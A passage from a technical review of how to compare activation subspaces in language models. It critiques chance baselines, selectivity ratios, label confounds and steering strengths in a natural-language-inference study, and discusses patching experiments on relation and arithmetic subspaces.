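- **Random parents.** When a random concept replaces the true parent, the cosine is far from zero. This is what near-perpendicularity predicts, since if child c and parent p are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between c − p and p is −0.71. High dimensionality alone therefore doesn't explain the result.
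- **Shuffled words.** When the vectors are randomly reassigned to words, the cosine stays near zero. This confirms that shared words alone can produce the pattern, as in the blegg example.
- **Shuffled words with split data.** When each concept's vector comes from its own random 70% of the words, the cosine for shuffled words moves to about −0.2, but the cosine for the real words stays near zero.

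The last control is the most informative because it works like a test on held-out data. With perpendicular token vectors and simple averages, a child that covers only a quarter to half of its parent's words would have a cosine of −0.16 to −0.24 because of the incomplete overlap, close to the value for shuffled words. The real vectors do not show this shift because animal words have something in common beyond the particular words in the sample.

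The critique was right about the original evidence, and the revised paper supports a narrower version of the claim about hierarchy. Park replies that the contribution of the polytope result was to define concept vectors with a meaningful length, which leads naturally to polytopes. That doesn't explain why random categories form polytopes too, so the polytopes still don't count as evidence.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, question what causes the remaining pattern. They built artificial word vectors using only the tendency of words to appear together more often when they are closer in WordNet. These vectors passed the same test, including the 70% split, with cosines near zero for true parents but not for shuffled ones. The geometry can therefore be real even if the model has no special mechanism for hierarchies.

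*Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested whitening on a different task, carrying concept directions from one language to another. Across 68 combinations of model and language pair, whitening beat the unwhitened method 50.3% of the time. A control that kept the amounts of stretching but applied them along random directions won 51.0% of the time. This gives no support to the idea that the particular directions used for whitening matter semantically, though it doesn't test the theorem about hierarchy.

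### Text subspaces in Llama 3 8B

Chance overlap matters especially when subspaces take up much of the space. The pseudonymous blog post *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space* (tailcalled, 2024) estimated a subspace for each of four short texts. It stacked the residual-stream vectors from all layers and tokens into a matrix, computed its SVD, and forced every layer's output into the top n directions. It then searched for the n at which the model gave the text as high a probability as it did without the restriction. For a text about the meaning of life, n was 1,886 of the 4,096 dimensions, and the average for the four texts was about 64% of the space.

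The pairwise overlaps matched k₁k₂/d to within about 1%. This surprised Tailcalled, because one would expect English texts to share some directions for grammar and differ in others for topic. Tailcalled suggests that the model may use all its dimensions for everything, or that mixing layers hid the structure.

Another possibility is that the test could hardly have found shared structure. Two subspaces that each take up 64% of the space have about 2,621 dimensions, so they must share at least 1,146, and by chance S would be 1,677. Suppose all texts shared a core of 100 directions and the rest were random. Then S would be

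100 + 2,521² / 3,996 ≈ 1,690,

which is only 0.8% higher. A core of 100 directions could hold most of the activations' energy and still disappear into the 1% error.

A larger follow-up in the same post suggests that there is such structure. Tailcalled combined the subspaces of 1,291 generated texts and computed how many texts used each direction. The counts ranged from about 625 to nearly all 1,291. If the subspaces were random, all the counts should lie within about 40 of their average. The much wider range means that the texts use some directions more than others, even though pairwise overlaps barely show it. Tailcalled takes the counts as evidence that no direction is specific to one domain, since even the least-used one appears in about half the texts.

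### Noise ceilings and energy

A split-half ceiling, like the one for the hippocampus recordings, helps distinguish a low overlap caused by different concepts from one caused by noisy estimates. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) applies this idea to comparisons between models. If the agreement between repeated estimates is r_A for one model and r_B for the other, the highest agreement to expect between the models is √(r_A r_B).

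For example, if two gender subspaces estimated from separate halves of the data overlap by 50%, and two profession subspaces by 72%, the ceiling is √(0.50 × 0.72) = 60%. An overlap of 30% between gender and profession is then half the overlap expected if the two concepts shared the same subspace. The comparison between concepts should also use subspaces estimated from half the data, since the full dataset gives less noisy estimates. The ratio of overlap to ceiling should be reported with the raw overlap, because dividing by a low ceiling amplifies noise. For subspaces with several dimensions, the formula is approximate.

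Comparing split halves also shows whether small differences in angle are reliable. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) measured angles for 40 language models acting as judges. On one dataset, nearly all the angles were between 85° and 90°. Each judge's angle changed by only 2.2° on average between halves, but the ranking of the judges in one half was unrelated to their ranking in the other.

The remaining problem is that S counts strong and weak directions equally. An energy-weighted overlap instead measures how much of one concept's data the other's subspace captures:

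(σ₁²c₁ + σ₂²c₂ + …) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …),

where σⱼ is the singular value of direction j and cⱼ is that direction's capture in the other subspace. If a ten-dimensional subspace has 91% of its energy in one direction and 1% in each of the others, sharing one direction gives a geometric overlap of 10% either way. The energy-weighted overlap is 91% if the shared direction is the strong one and 1% if it is a weak one. The alignment index from motor cortex research is a normalised version of this measure.

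### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. Estimate both subspaces with the same method, number of examples and k. If there is no good reason to choose one k, plot the overlap for every k alongside its chance level. Nava and Wyart do this for hierarchies of 15 words, where chance is k/15 and the curve has to reach 100% at k = 15.
2. If the dimensions have to differ, report S, k₁, k₂ and d, and divide S by each dimension in turn. List the principal angles too, since one shared direction can disappear in an average.
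3. Compute a separate chance level for each pair. k₁k₂/d rules out only an effect of size, so add covariance-matched draws.
4. Measure the overlap between split halves of each concept's data, keeping related examples in the same half.
5. Report the energy-weighted overlap in both directions. *Keep It CALM* (2026), a study of unsafe image generation, defines both a geometric overlap and a measure of captured energy.
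6. Before interpreting a low overlap, check that the method could have detected a higher one. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) does this with artificial data. With perpendicular effects, the measured overlap stayed at its chance level, and when the researchers placed part of one effect inside the other's subspace, the method detected it in 89% of runs at d = 2,048.

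## Operation subspaces in natural language inference

A language model can give the right answer without representing the step that makes it right. Aljaafari and colleagues studied this in natural language inference, where a model labels whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Negating an entailed hypothesis or replacing one of its words with an opposite turns it into a contradiction. The researchers asked whether activations distinguish these two edits or reflect only the new label, "contradiction".

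The paper concludes that four small models partly distinguish the operations, in subspaces that overlap with each other and with the label. This conclusion is cautious, but some of the numbers supporting it are weaker evidence than they appear.

### Six operations and two labels

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,800 examples, 300 for each of six operations. Each example consists of a premise, a hypothesis that the premise entails, and an edited hypothesis. In the earlier negation example, the premise is "The company hired three new engineers last month".

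| Operation | Edit to the hypothesis | New label | Median length in tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Negate the main predicate | Contradiction | 6, 8 |
| Antonymy | Replace a word with its opposite | Contradiction | 5, 5 |
| Quantification | Replace a quantifier, such as "some" with "no" | Contradiction | 10, 11 |
| Abstraction | Replace a term with a more general one | Neutral | 9, 11 |
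| Specification | Replace a term with a more specific one | Neutral | 6, 6 |
| Co-hyponymy | Replace a term with another from the same category | Neutral | 8, 8 |

They ran Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3-mini and Gemma-3-4B on every example and took the difference between the activations for the edited and original hypotheses. They computed these differences at every layer for the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, which gives twelve combinations of model and component. For each operation, they centred the differences, computed the SVD and kept the top four directions. Keeping two or eight directions instead did not substantively change the order of the results.

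Claude wrote the sentences for each operation separately, and the sets differ in more than the edit. For example, the original hypotheses have 4 to 6 tokens for antonymy and 5 to 13 for abstraction. Taking differences doesn't fully solve this, because the effect of an edit can depend on the sentence around it. A classifier might therefore recognise the kind of sentence instead of the operation. Applying several operations to the same hypotheses would prevent this.

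The label for abstraction is also puzzling, because making a term more general usually preserves entailment. For example, a company that hired engineers also hired people. The result is neutral only in certain contexts, such as after "no". If no engineers left, it doesn't follow that no employees left. Claude was instructed to discard any edited hypothesis that was still entailed, so the abstraction examples may rely on such contexts. If so, their logical structure differs from that of most other examples.

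### What a selectivity of 1 means

The main geometric measure is the selectivity ratio. For a given operation, it is

ρ = (mean squared projection of its own differences) / (mean squared projection of the other operations' differences),

where both projections are onto that operation's four-dimensional subspace. The ratio is close to 1 in early layers and rises later in the network. At the layer where it peaks, the ratios for all operations together are:

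| Model | Residual stream | Attention output | MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.34 | 1.51 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.27 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1.16 | 1.52 | 1.90 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.35 | 1.70 | 2.07 |

Aljaafari and colleagues treat 1 as the neutral value, meaning no preference for the operation's own subspace. For a single operation, this is correct only if all operations change the activations by the same amount. In a random subspace, the average capture of k/d appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and leaves

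neutral ρ ≈ (mean squared length of the operation's own differences) / (mean squared length of the others' differences).

Suppose the differences for one operation have a mean squared length of 200, and those for each of the other five have 100. In a random subspace, the first operation has a selectivity of about 200/100 = 2. Each of the others has about 100/120 = 0.83, because the first operation raises the mean of its comparison group to 120.

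Averaged over models and components, selectivity was 2.13 for abstraction, 1.96 for quantification, 1.88 for co-hyponymy, 1.21 for specification and 1.03 for negation. For negation and antonymy, it fell below 1 in several combinations of model and component, which the researchers attribute to overlap with other operations' subspaces. But the same ranking could arise if abstraction changed the activations more than antonymy did. Dividing each selectivity ratio by its neutral value would settle this, but that requires the operations' total energies, which are not in the paper's tables.

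Centring may also have lowered the ratio for negation. It removes the shift that the differences share, so the subspace can miss that shift, but the selectivity formula projects the uncentred differences, which still contain it, onto the subspace. An operation with a very consistent effect can therefore have most of its energy outside its own subspace. This plausibly applies to negation, because nearly every edit adds much the same words.

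The ratios in the table are less affected by unequal energies. Each ratio divides the average projection onto the operations' own subspaces by the average projection onto the other operations' subspaces. If both averages cover all six operations equally, the energies cancel. In the example, the mean squared length is 116.7 in both averages, so the neutral value is 1.

### Fitting and scoring on the same pairs

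A more serious problem for those ratios is that the formula scores each operation on the same pairs used to fit its subspace. The other operations' differences were not used in that fit, so the comparison favours the operation's own differences even when the operation has no distinct subspace.

The size of this bias depends on how the variance is spread. If all six operations produced differences with identical statistics, varying equally along 20 directions, the true selectivity would be 1. But the four directions with the most variance in a sample of 300 pairs would have about 1.4 times as much variance in that sample as in the others. Six of the twelve ratios in the table are below 1.4. For the isotropic noise considered earlier, the corresponding ratio would be about 15. If a few strong directions dominated every sample, the bias would be small. We therefore can't tell how much of the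 reported selectivity comes from fitting.

In related work, *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) measured how much more strongly individual neurons in language models respond to one concept than to others. For the most selective neurons in a representative model, this gap fell from about 6 standard deviations in the data used to select them to about 2 in held-out data. In the held-out data, several concepts fell below the level for pseudo-concepts.

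The significance test doesn't remove this bias. The paper describes the test in two ways. In one, the researchers draw random four-dimensional subspaces and recompute the ratio. In the other, they put the average projections in a six-by-six table, with a row for each operation's differences and a column for each subspace. They then shuffle the columns 5,000 times and check how often the average on the diagonal is at least as high as it was before shuffling.

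Shuffling is the more relevant test of specificity, because it compares each operation's own subspace with the others' rather than with arbitrary directions. But six columns have only 720 orderings, so an exact test can't give a p-value below 1/720, or about 0.0014. The reported p-values, from 0.001 to 0.005, are compatible with either description. Both tests compare a subspace's score on the data it was fitted to with the scores of subspaces that weren't fitted to that data, so either could give a significant result for pure noise.

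The fix needs no new model runs. One could estimate each subspace from 150 pairs, compute its selectivity on the other 150, and compare that with the selectivity of subspaces refitted after shuffling the operation names.

### Six-way decoding

Aljaafari and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to identify the operation from the projected differences. With five-fold cross-validation, accuracy at the best layer averaged 95.5% over the twelve combinations. The lowest was 84.8%, for Gemma's MLP output, and the highest was 99.9%, for Gemma's residual stream. The component with the lowest accuracy had the highest selectivity, so higher selectivity doesn't always come with higher accuracy.

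Some of the best layers are very early. In the MLP output of Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy peaked at 95.9% in the second layer, where selectivity is still near 1. This suggests the classifier can rely on individual words, such as "not" or "no", before the model has computed how they affect the inference.

The paper describes these accuracies as well above random-subspace baselines, but the only baseline in the accuracy table is the guessing level of 1/6 (16.7%), which random subspaces can also beat. The methods section describes a random control, with five draws of four dimensions each, but it differs from the main experiment in two ways that could matter.

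The random-subspace control may have used fewer coordinates than the main classifier, which used projections onto "the per-operation subspaces". If that means all six at once, the classifier received up to 24 coordinates, but the control used only four. A fair control would then combine six random four-dimensional subspaces. The control accuracy is also an average over layers, while the main result is the accuracy at the best layer.

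### Separating the operation from the label

Of the six operations, three always produce contradictions and three always produce neutral pairs. A classifier that detected only the label could therefore narrow the six options to three, and a subspace estimated for negation could instead represent the contradiction label. Aljaafari and colleagues call this a genuine identifiability concern and address it with several controls.

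The most direct control is to classify the operation among examples with the same label. Guessing would then give 33.3% accuracy, and knowing the label wouldn't help. Mean accuracy was 53.9% for the three contradiction operations and 65.5% for the three neutral ones. The lowest accuracies for any combination of model and component were 41.7% and 52.3%, both above guessing. This is the best evidence in the study that activation differences contain information beyond the label, although that information could be about the type of sentence.

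These figures are hard to reconcile with the six-way result. Whenever a six-way classifier chooses the right operation, it would also choose it from just the three operations with that label. If the operations are equally common, the average of the two within-label accuracies should therefore be at least as high as the six-way accuracy, but it is 59.7%, compared with 95.5%. A separately trained three-way classifier might do slightly worse than a six-way classifier limited to those three operations, but not by 36 points. Even the highest within-label accuracies for any combination, 68.7% and 78.0%, average only 73%, which is below the lowest six-way accuracy of 84.8%.

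So the two analyses must have used different features, layers or procedures. The selectivity figures also support this conclusion. In the label controls, selectivity before any correction averages 1.185 across all six operations. The five averages listed earlier add up to 8.21, so antonymy, the sixth operation, would need a selectivity of −1.10, but a ratio of squared lengths cannot be negative. The earlier averages come from the layers where selectivity peaks, while the label controls may average over layers. That could also explain the lower within-label accuracy.

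A more serious possibility is that the six-way analysis projected each difference onto its own operation's basis. This would leak the operation label to the classifier, because choosing the basis requires knowing the operation. Suppose two operations cause identical changes, each with a component of about 3 along a direction v. Because the signs of singular vectors are arbitrary, the SVD might return v for one operation and −v for the other. The coordinates would then be near 3 for one operation and near −3 for the other, so a classifier could separate the operations even though the changes they cause are identical.

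This error is inferred from the mismatch in accuracies and has not been confirmed. The phrase "per-operation subspaces" fits both the leaky procedure and the correct one, which projects every difference onto all six bases. Checking the code or repeating the within-label test on the six-way features would show which one the researchers used. A clustering analysis adds a little to the doubt, because the researchers found no well-separated clusters in any of the twelve combinations after reducing the projected differences to two dimensions. But classes can be linearly separable without forming clusters, and the reduction can hide a separation.

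### Why removing the label raises selectivity

As another control, the researchers estimated a label subspace with an SVD, removed it from the differences and measured selectivity again. The label subspace contained 87.8% of the variance of the differences, and removing it raised mean selectivity from 1.185 to 2.841. The researchers take this increase as evidence that operation-specific structure remains and becomes more concentrated.

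A rise like this follows almost automatically from removing a large shared component. Set the energy of the other operations' differences in the subspace to 1, so that the operation's own energy is 1.185. If the label directions contribute the same amount s to both, removing them gives

(1.185 − s) / (1 − s).

The ratio is 1.37 for s = 0.5, 2.52 for s = 0.878, and 2.84 for s just under 0.90. The gap between the two energies stays at 0.185, so the ratio rises only because that gap is divided by a smaller energy, about a tenth of the original when s is near 0.90. This calculation is only approximate because the published figures average many ratios, but it shows that a rise to 2.8 doesn't require any new or stronger structure.

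Removing the same percentage from both energies would leave the ratio unchanged, so the rise suggests that the shared part is about equally large for an operation's own differences and for the others', and that what remains is more specific to the operation. But fitting could also produce the rise. Without the dominant directions, the variance is spread more evenly, which makes the fitting advantage larger. If the researchers refitted the subspaces after the removal, 300 pairs of pure noise spread evenly over 160 dimensions would give a selectivity of about 2.8 on the fitting data. Held-out pairs are needed here too, to test whether fitting explains the rise.

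The 87.8% may also overstate how much of the variation concerns the label. The SVD ranks directions by variance, whether or not they separate the labels, and the averages for two labels differ along only one direction. Much of the "label subspace" could therefore be variation that any edit produces, such as changes in wording and sentence length. If so, operations and labels are less entangled than the figure suggests.

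Since most of the variation is shared, an SVD of one operation's differences will return mostly shared directions. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this situation. For each class of text, they compute a matrix of the variation around a common centre, subtract a multiple of the average matrix for the other classes, and keep the top eigenvectors. This favours directions in which the target class varies more than the others.

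In a test of projection onto the contrastive subspace, about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. Before projection, a steering vector based on class means had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its score on a steering benchmark was 46% lower than with balanced topics. Projection reduced the cosine to 0.071 and the drop in score to 12%. Applied to the six operations, projection could reduce what all edits have in common, but it couldn't remove a confound specific to one operation, such as the short sentences used for antonymy.

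Separating the operation from the label completely would require each operation to occur with several labels. Negation can produce entailment as well as contradiction. "The shop is closed" contradicts "The shop is open" but entails "The shop is not open". Aljaafari and colleagues leave such a crossed design to future work.

### Steering with the mean shift and the top singular vector

The researchers tested whether these directions affect predictions by adding them to the residual stream at each layer in turn, with strengths of 5, 10 and 20. They compared the mean shift with the top singular vector of the centred differences. They added the direction to induce the operation in the forward test, subtracted it to undo the operation in the inverse test, and counted how often the predicted label changed to the intended one.

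Steering changed predictions in the two Qwen models and Phi-3. The mean shift did better in 20 of the 33 comparisons that weren't ties (12 of 16 in the forward test and 8 of 17 in the inverse test). Its flip rate was 6.6 percentage points higher on average, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.157). These results are much less one-sided than those of Im and Li's steering tests.

The mixed result comes mostly from the inverse test on Qwen3-1.7B, where the singular vector did better than the mean shift on all six operations, by an average of 34 points. Without that test, the mean shift would be ahead by an average of 15 points. The researchers suggest that the best directions for inducing an operation may differ from the best ones for removing it.

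An unaligned sign may explain some of the singular vector's failures. In Qwen2.5-3B, adding the mean shift for antonymy flipped 100% of predictions and subtracting it flipped 92%. Adding the singular vector flipped 0% and subtracting it flipped 2%. A vector with the wrong sign would fail both tests, but so would a vector unrelated to the label. The paper doesn't describe any step to align the sign.

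Xenos and colleagues did align the sign of their singular vector with the mean difference, and they computed the vector without first removing that difference. The mean difference still did better than the singular vector on personality and emotion benchmarks in all three models, but only by 0.5 to 6.4 points out of 100.

Each published flip rate is also the best of roughly 80 to 110 combinations of layer and strength. Every rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests about 50 test examples, so a rate of 6% probably means three examples. Selecting the best setting could by itself produce rates that low. Rates near 100% are clearly real effects, but strong steering could produce them by making the model give the same answer to everything. Ruling this out requires a comparison with random directions of equal length, with their best settings selected in the same way.

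A changed label is also weak evidence of which operation the model has represented, because three operations share each label. A vector that merely favoured the answer "contradiction" would succeed for negation, antonymy and quantification. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* supports this concern. The researchers estimated steering vectors on MNLI, a standard inference dataset, with each label assigned to a letter, and then reassigned the letters. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the vectors favoured the original letters more than the original meanings. They mainly followed the meanings only in the Qwen model.

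A better test uses an outcome that only one operation would produce. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) estimates a negation direction from pairs such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight", then tests whether steering adds or removes negation in generated text.

### Why Gemma did not respond

Gemma has the highest selectivity, but steering flipped none of its predictions. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that a model's operation subspaces can be well organised but hard to control by steering. They suggest this is because the MLP blocks contribute most to Gemma's answers and the evidence for the label builds up in three phases instead of rising steadily.

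However, the selectivity of 2.07 is for the MLP output, while the steering took place in the residual stream. Gemma's selectivity in the residual stream is 1.35, almost the same as the 1.34 for Qwen3-1.7B, which did respond to steering. The contrast between selectivity and steering is therefore much smaller than it first appears.

The strength of the steering is a bigger problem. A singular vector has length 1, so a strength of 20 adds a vector of length 20 in every model. But the models' activations differ greatly in scale. Taking the square root of the mean squared projection gives the typical length of the operation differences inside their own subspaces:

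| Model | Typical length inside the subspace | A vector of length 20, as a multiple | Mean forward flip rate, singular vector | Mean forward flip rate, mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.7 | 7.4 | 46% | 57% |
| Phi-3-mini | 4.9 | 4.0 | 32% | 53% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12.9 | 1.5 | 8% | 24% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 43.4 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

Relative to the natural size of the differences, the strongest steering was 16 times weaker in Gemma than in Qwen2.5-3B. The forward flip rates rank in the same order as the relative strengths. This suggests that steering in Gemma may have been too weak, although the comparison covers only four models and the inverse results for the singular vector don't follow this order. Matching the relative strength in Qwen2.5-3B would take a value of about 320 in Gemma.

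This calculation uses projections at the layer with the highest selectivity and assumes that the table lists squared lengths, which the formula uses. If the table lists plain lengths, the gap is even larger. The argument applies to the mean shift only if the researchers also scaled it to length 1. If they didn't, a strength of 20 would add twenty times the whole mean shift, and steering might have failed in Gemma because the added vector was too large rather than too small.

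Another study supports the explanation based on scale. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) computed the difference between average activations for positive and negative words. Its length peaked above 10,000 in Gemma-3-4B, at about 1,150 in Qwen3-4B and below 25 in Llama-3.2-3B. They steered with multiples of this difference, restricted to selected coordinates, so the steering strength grew with the model's scale. Gemma was the easiest model to steer with this method. With vectors from English words, English text took on the intended sentiment 95% of the time in Gemma, compared with 66% in Llama and 45% in Qwen. They used base models and a different task, but Gemma-3-4B is evidently not resistant to steering in general.

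Wu and colleagues show that the choice of layer and steering strength can distort comparisons between models. With a fixed layer and a fixed strength relative to the activations, the share of concepts they could steer varied erratically across five Qwen3 models, from 25% to 88%. When they chose the layer and strength for each model, using concepts separate from those they tested, the share ranged from 71% to 100%. Xenos and colleagues likewise set the strength as a fraction of each activation's length.

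Counting changed labels can also miss an effect of steering. The gap between the scores for competing labels grows much larger in Gemma than in the other models, so steering could shift Gemma's scores without changing which label scores higher. Reporting the change in the gap would show this.

### Interference between operations

The researchers also applied each operation's singular vector to examples of the other operations, and subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length. At a strength of 20, averaged over models and layers, most of the 30 pairs showed little interference. The largest values were 0.112 for the specification vector on antonymy examples, 0.095 for specification on quantification and 0.083 for co-hyponymy on antonymy. Interference differed greatly between models. It was above 0.07 for 20 of the pairs in Qwen2.5-3B, 12 in Phi-3 and 6 in Qwen3-1.7B, and near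 zero for all pairs in Gemma.

Selectivity did not predict interference. Specification, with a selectivity of 1.21, interfered most with other operations. Negation had a selectivity of 1.03 and interfered least, averaging 0.018. Abstraction had a selectivity of 2.13 and an average interference of 0.028. The researchers conclude that a selective subspace is neither necessary nor sufficient for an independent effect. This is plausible, but they tested only six operations, and the selectivity values have the problems described above.

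They also used interference to test for label effects. They argue that if interference came from shared labels, it should be stronger between operations with the same label. In all four models, the difference was small and not significant (p ≥ 0.72). In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, average interference was 0.100 for both same-label and different-label pairs.

Whether this argument works depends on which of its two definitions of interference the paper used. One counts predictions that change to the label of the operation being tested, and the other counts predictions that change to any other label. Suppose the specification vector simply pushes predictions towards "neutral" and is applied to antonymy examples, whose label is "contradiction". Under the first definition this push would not count as interference, so effects driven by the label would appear mainly between operations with the same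 label. Under the second it would count, so they would appear mainly between operations with different labels. Four of the five largest interference values are for pairs with different labels. Singular vectors with arbitrary signs would make the comparison even less clear, because some would push predictions towards their operation's label and others away from it.

### Which findings survive

There is stronger evidence that the operations overlap heavily than that they are distinct. Scoring subspaces on the data used to fit them can only make them look more selective than they are, and the ratios for all operations together are still only 1.16 to 2.07. The researchers acknowledge this overlap and describe the operations as neither independent of the label nor cleanly separate modules.

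The within-label accuracies also remain evidence that activation differences contain more than the label. But each operation has its own set of sentences, so the accuracies don't yet show that the additional information is about the operation. The researchers acknowledge that generated data may contain lexical regularities or templates, that an edit can't isolate one change of meaning perfectly, and that their results apply to controlled examples and models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters.

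The steering results show that some of the directions can change the predicted label in three of the models, but not that the vectors induce particular operations or that Gemma is hard to steer. The ranking of operations by selectivity and the claim that decoding beats random subspaces can't be supported without the missing baselines. Most of these baselines could be computed from the existing 1,800 examples, but separating operations from labels and sentence types would require new examples.

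## Testing whether the model uses the subspace

A probe may read a label from a part of the activations that no later layer uses. Suppose the next layer reads only the first coordinate in the earlier example, where every activation has the form (y, y). Probes on either coordinate do equally well, but changing the second one has no effect on the output. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* reports a similar result in Llama-3.1-8B. The best probe on a single attention head predicted which of two labels applied with 78.5% accuracy, but steering the heads whose probes were most accurate didn't raise the intended answer's score, even at the best setting the researchers tried.

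To find out whether the model uses a subspace, researchers have to change the activations while the model runs and measure the effect on the output.

### Four interventions and their controls

Let P be the projection onto the subspace. Removal replaces an activation x with x − Px. Patching takes a second run of the model, the donor, and copies over only the part of its activation that lies inside the subspace:

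x_new = x + P(x_donor − x).

Complement patching copies everything except that part. Steering within the subspace adds a vector that lies inside it. Each intervention needs its own random control:

| Intervention | What a large effect suggests | Matching random control |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The model needs something in the subspace | Subspaces of the same dimension that remove about as much energy |
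| Patching | The subspace can carry the information by itself | Subspaces of the same dimension that capture about as much of the difference between the two runs |
| Complement patching | The rest of the activation can carry the information by itself | Complements of those random subspaces |
| Steering | Later layers respond to this direction | Vectors of the same length, both inside and outside the subspace |

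By the k/d rule, isotropic random subspaces are too easy a control for removal and patching, but they are more useful for complement patching. Patching the complement of a small random subspace transfers nearly the whole difference, so it should have nearly the full effect. If patching the complement of the estimated subspace has no effect, the number of dimensions can't explain why.

The effects of patching a subspace and its complement don't have to add up to 100%. If each contains a copy of the information and the next layer needs only one, patching either can restore the full effect. If the next layer needs both copies to match, patching only one may have no effect. Removing the subspace can also be inconclusive, because the model may use the copy in the complement. A probe retrained after the removal would detect that copy.

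### Relations learned from examples in a prompt

Tang and colleagues ran the most complete set of patching tests, covering 34 relations, such as country–capital, with 90 queries each. They used the subspaces described earlier, which come from an SVD of the cross-covariance at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B with a 98% threshold. These subspaces have 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096.

They then copied activations from clean prompts into corrupted ones. The model answered 66.0% of the clean prompts correctly.

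| Part copied from the clean run | Dimensions | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Estimated subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Complement | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole activation | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |

A second test used entities that appear in two relations and measured how often patching made the model answer according to the other relation. Patching the estimated subspace succeeded in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.5% without patching. Patching a random subspace of the same dimension succeeded in 2.3% of cases, and patching a subspace estimated from an unrelated task succeeded in 3.3%.

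The result for the random subspace was predictable, because 73 random directions transfer only about 1.8% of the squared difference between two activations. The subspace from the unrelated task is a better control, because the researchers fitted it in the same way. Its failure shows that fitting a subspace to an arbitrary task isn't enough. But that subspace may still have failed because it captured little of the difference between these runs. An energy-matched control would rule this out.

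The 0% for the complement doesn't hold in all of the paper's tests. In another experiment, the researchers computed how the activation changed when they added examples to a prompt, then inserted either the subspace part or the complement part of that change into a run without examples. With twelve examples, the full model reached 75% accuracy. Inserting the subspace part gave about 66%, and inserting the complement part gave 58%. If the accuracy without examples was again about 40%, the complement recovered about half of the gain. Tang and colleagues therefore describe the subspace as the dominant carrier of the information, but not the only one.

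The results were similar in Qwen2.5-7B, where 45 of 3,584 dimensions recovered 83.7% of the gap. Patching the complement lowered accuracy from 32.5% to 21.0%. Combining parts of two runs can produce activations unlike any the model normally computes, so a failed patch doesn't prove that the patched part contains nothing useful.

They also tested whether the model could infer from examples that it should translate English words into French or Spanish. A 92-dimensional subspace recovered 40.5% of the gap, compared with 72.0% for the whole activation and 1.0% for the complement. Attempts to switch the output language succeeded in about 66% of cases with the subspace and in 72% with the whole activation.

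These experiments are good evidence that the subspace affects the answer, but weaker evidence that it represents the relation, because it could instead encode the answer. The labels used to estimate it were the vectors the model uses to score the correct answers, and layer 30 is the second-to-last layer. In the patching test, both runs use the same question, so copying "Paris" would work as well as copying the idea of a capital city. The swaps have the same problem, since both runs concern the same entity.

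A donor prompt about a different entity would distinguish the two explanations. Patching the subspace from a clean run about Japan into a corrupted run about France should make the model output "Paris" if the subspace carries the relation, and "Tokyo" if it carries the answer.

The paper offers some geometric evidence that the subspace represents more than the prompt's format. It uses a silhouette score, which is close to 1 when groups form tight, separate clusters and close to 0 when they overlap. The activations scored 0.411 inside the subspace and 0.112 in the full space when grouped by relation, and −0.007 and 0.129 when grouped by prompt format. But the answers to one relation tend to be similar words, such as names of languages, so a subspace that represents answers rather than relations could produce the same clusters.

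### Numbers shared across operations

*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas et al., 2026) studied how Gemma4-12B-it, a model that accepts text and images, represents the result of an addition or subtraction. It used distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a subspace by gradient descent instead of an SVD. DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts a set of directions until patching them makes the model give the donor's answer. For each combination of operation and input format, DAS found a 22-dimensional subspace of the 3,840-dimensional residual stream at layer 43. Patching these subspaces produced the donor's complete answer in 69 to 86% of cases.

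One experiment tested whether addition and subtraction share a subspace by using the subspace found for one operation to patch the other. This recovered 77.3% of the effect on average, on a scale where a random subspace scores 0% and the operation's own subspace scores 100%. Reusing an operation's subspace between text and images recovered only 53.2%, but rotating and rescaling the change before patching it in raised that to 91.4%. With a random rotation, recovery was close to zero.

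The random subspaces in this comparison came from the span of the principal components that hold 90% of the variance. This restriction also matters when measuring the overlap between a learned subspace and the nine directions that distinguish the ten digits in the model's output. For addition in text, the overlap was 42 times the level expected from isotropic random subspaces, but random subspaces within the principal components reached 24 times that level. The learned subspace therefore overlaps the digit directions less than twice as much as a random high-variance subspace does.

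Removing these nine digit directions from the learned subspaces reduced the success rate of patching from 69.5–86.5% to below 1%. Removing nine random directions reduced it much less, to 34–79%. The random directions probably came from within the learned subspaces, because nine directions drawn from all 3,840 dimensions would have barely overlapped with them. This makes them a demanding control.

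The researchers then split each subspace into a nine-dimensional part aligned with the digit directions and a 13-dimensional hidden part perpendicular to them. The hidden part has no direct effect on the scores for the digits.

 

The hidden part clearly contains the number. After aligning two conditions on 80 of the 100 possible results, the researchers matched the other 20 to the right number 75.5% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Accuracy was 38.3% with random 13-dimensional subspaces perpendicular to the digit directions, and 5.2% when the numbers were shuffled. But patching the hidden part alone produced the donor's full answer in only 3 to 6% of cases.

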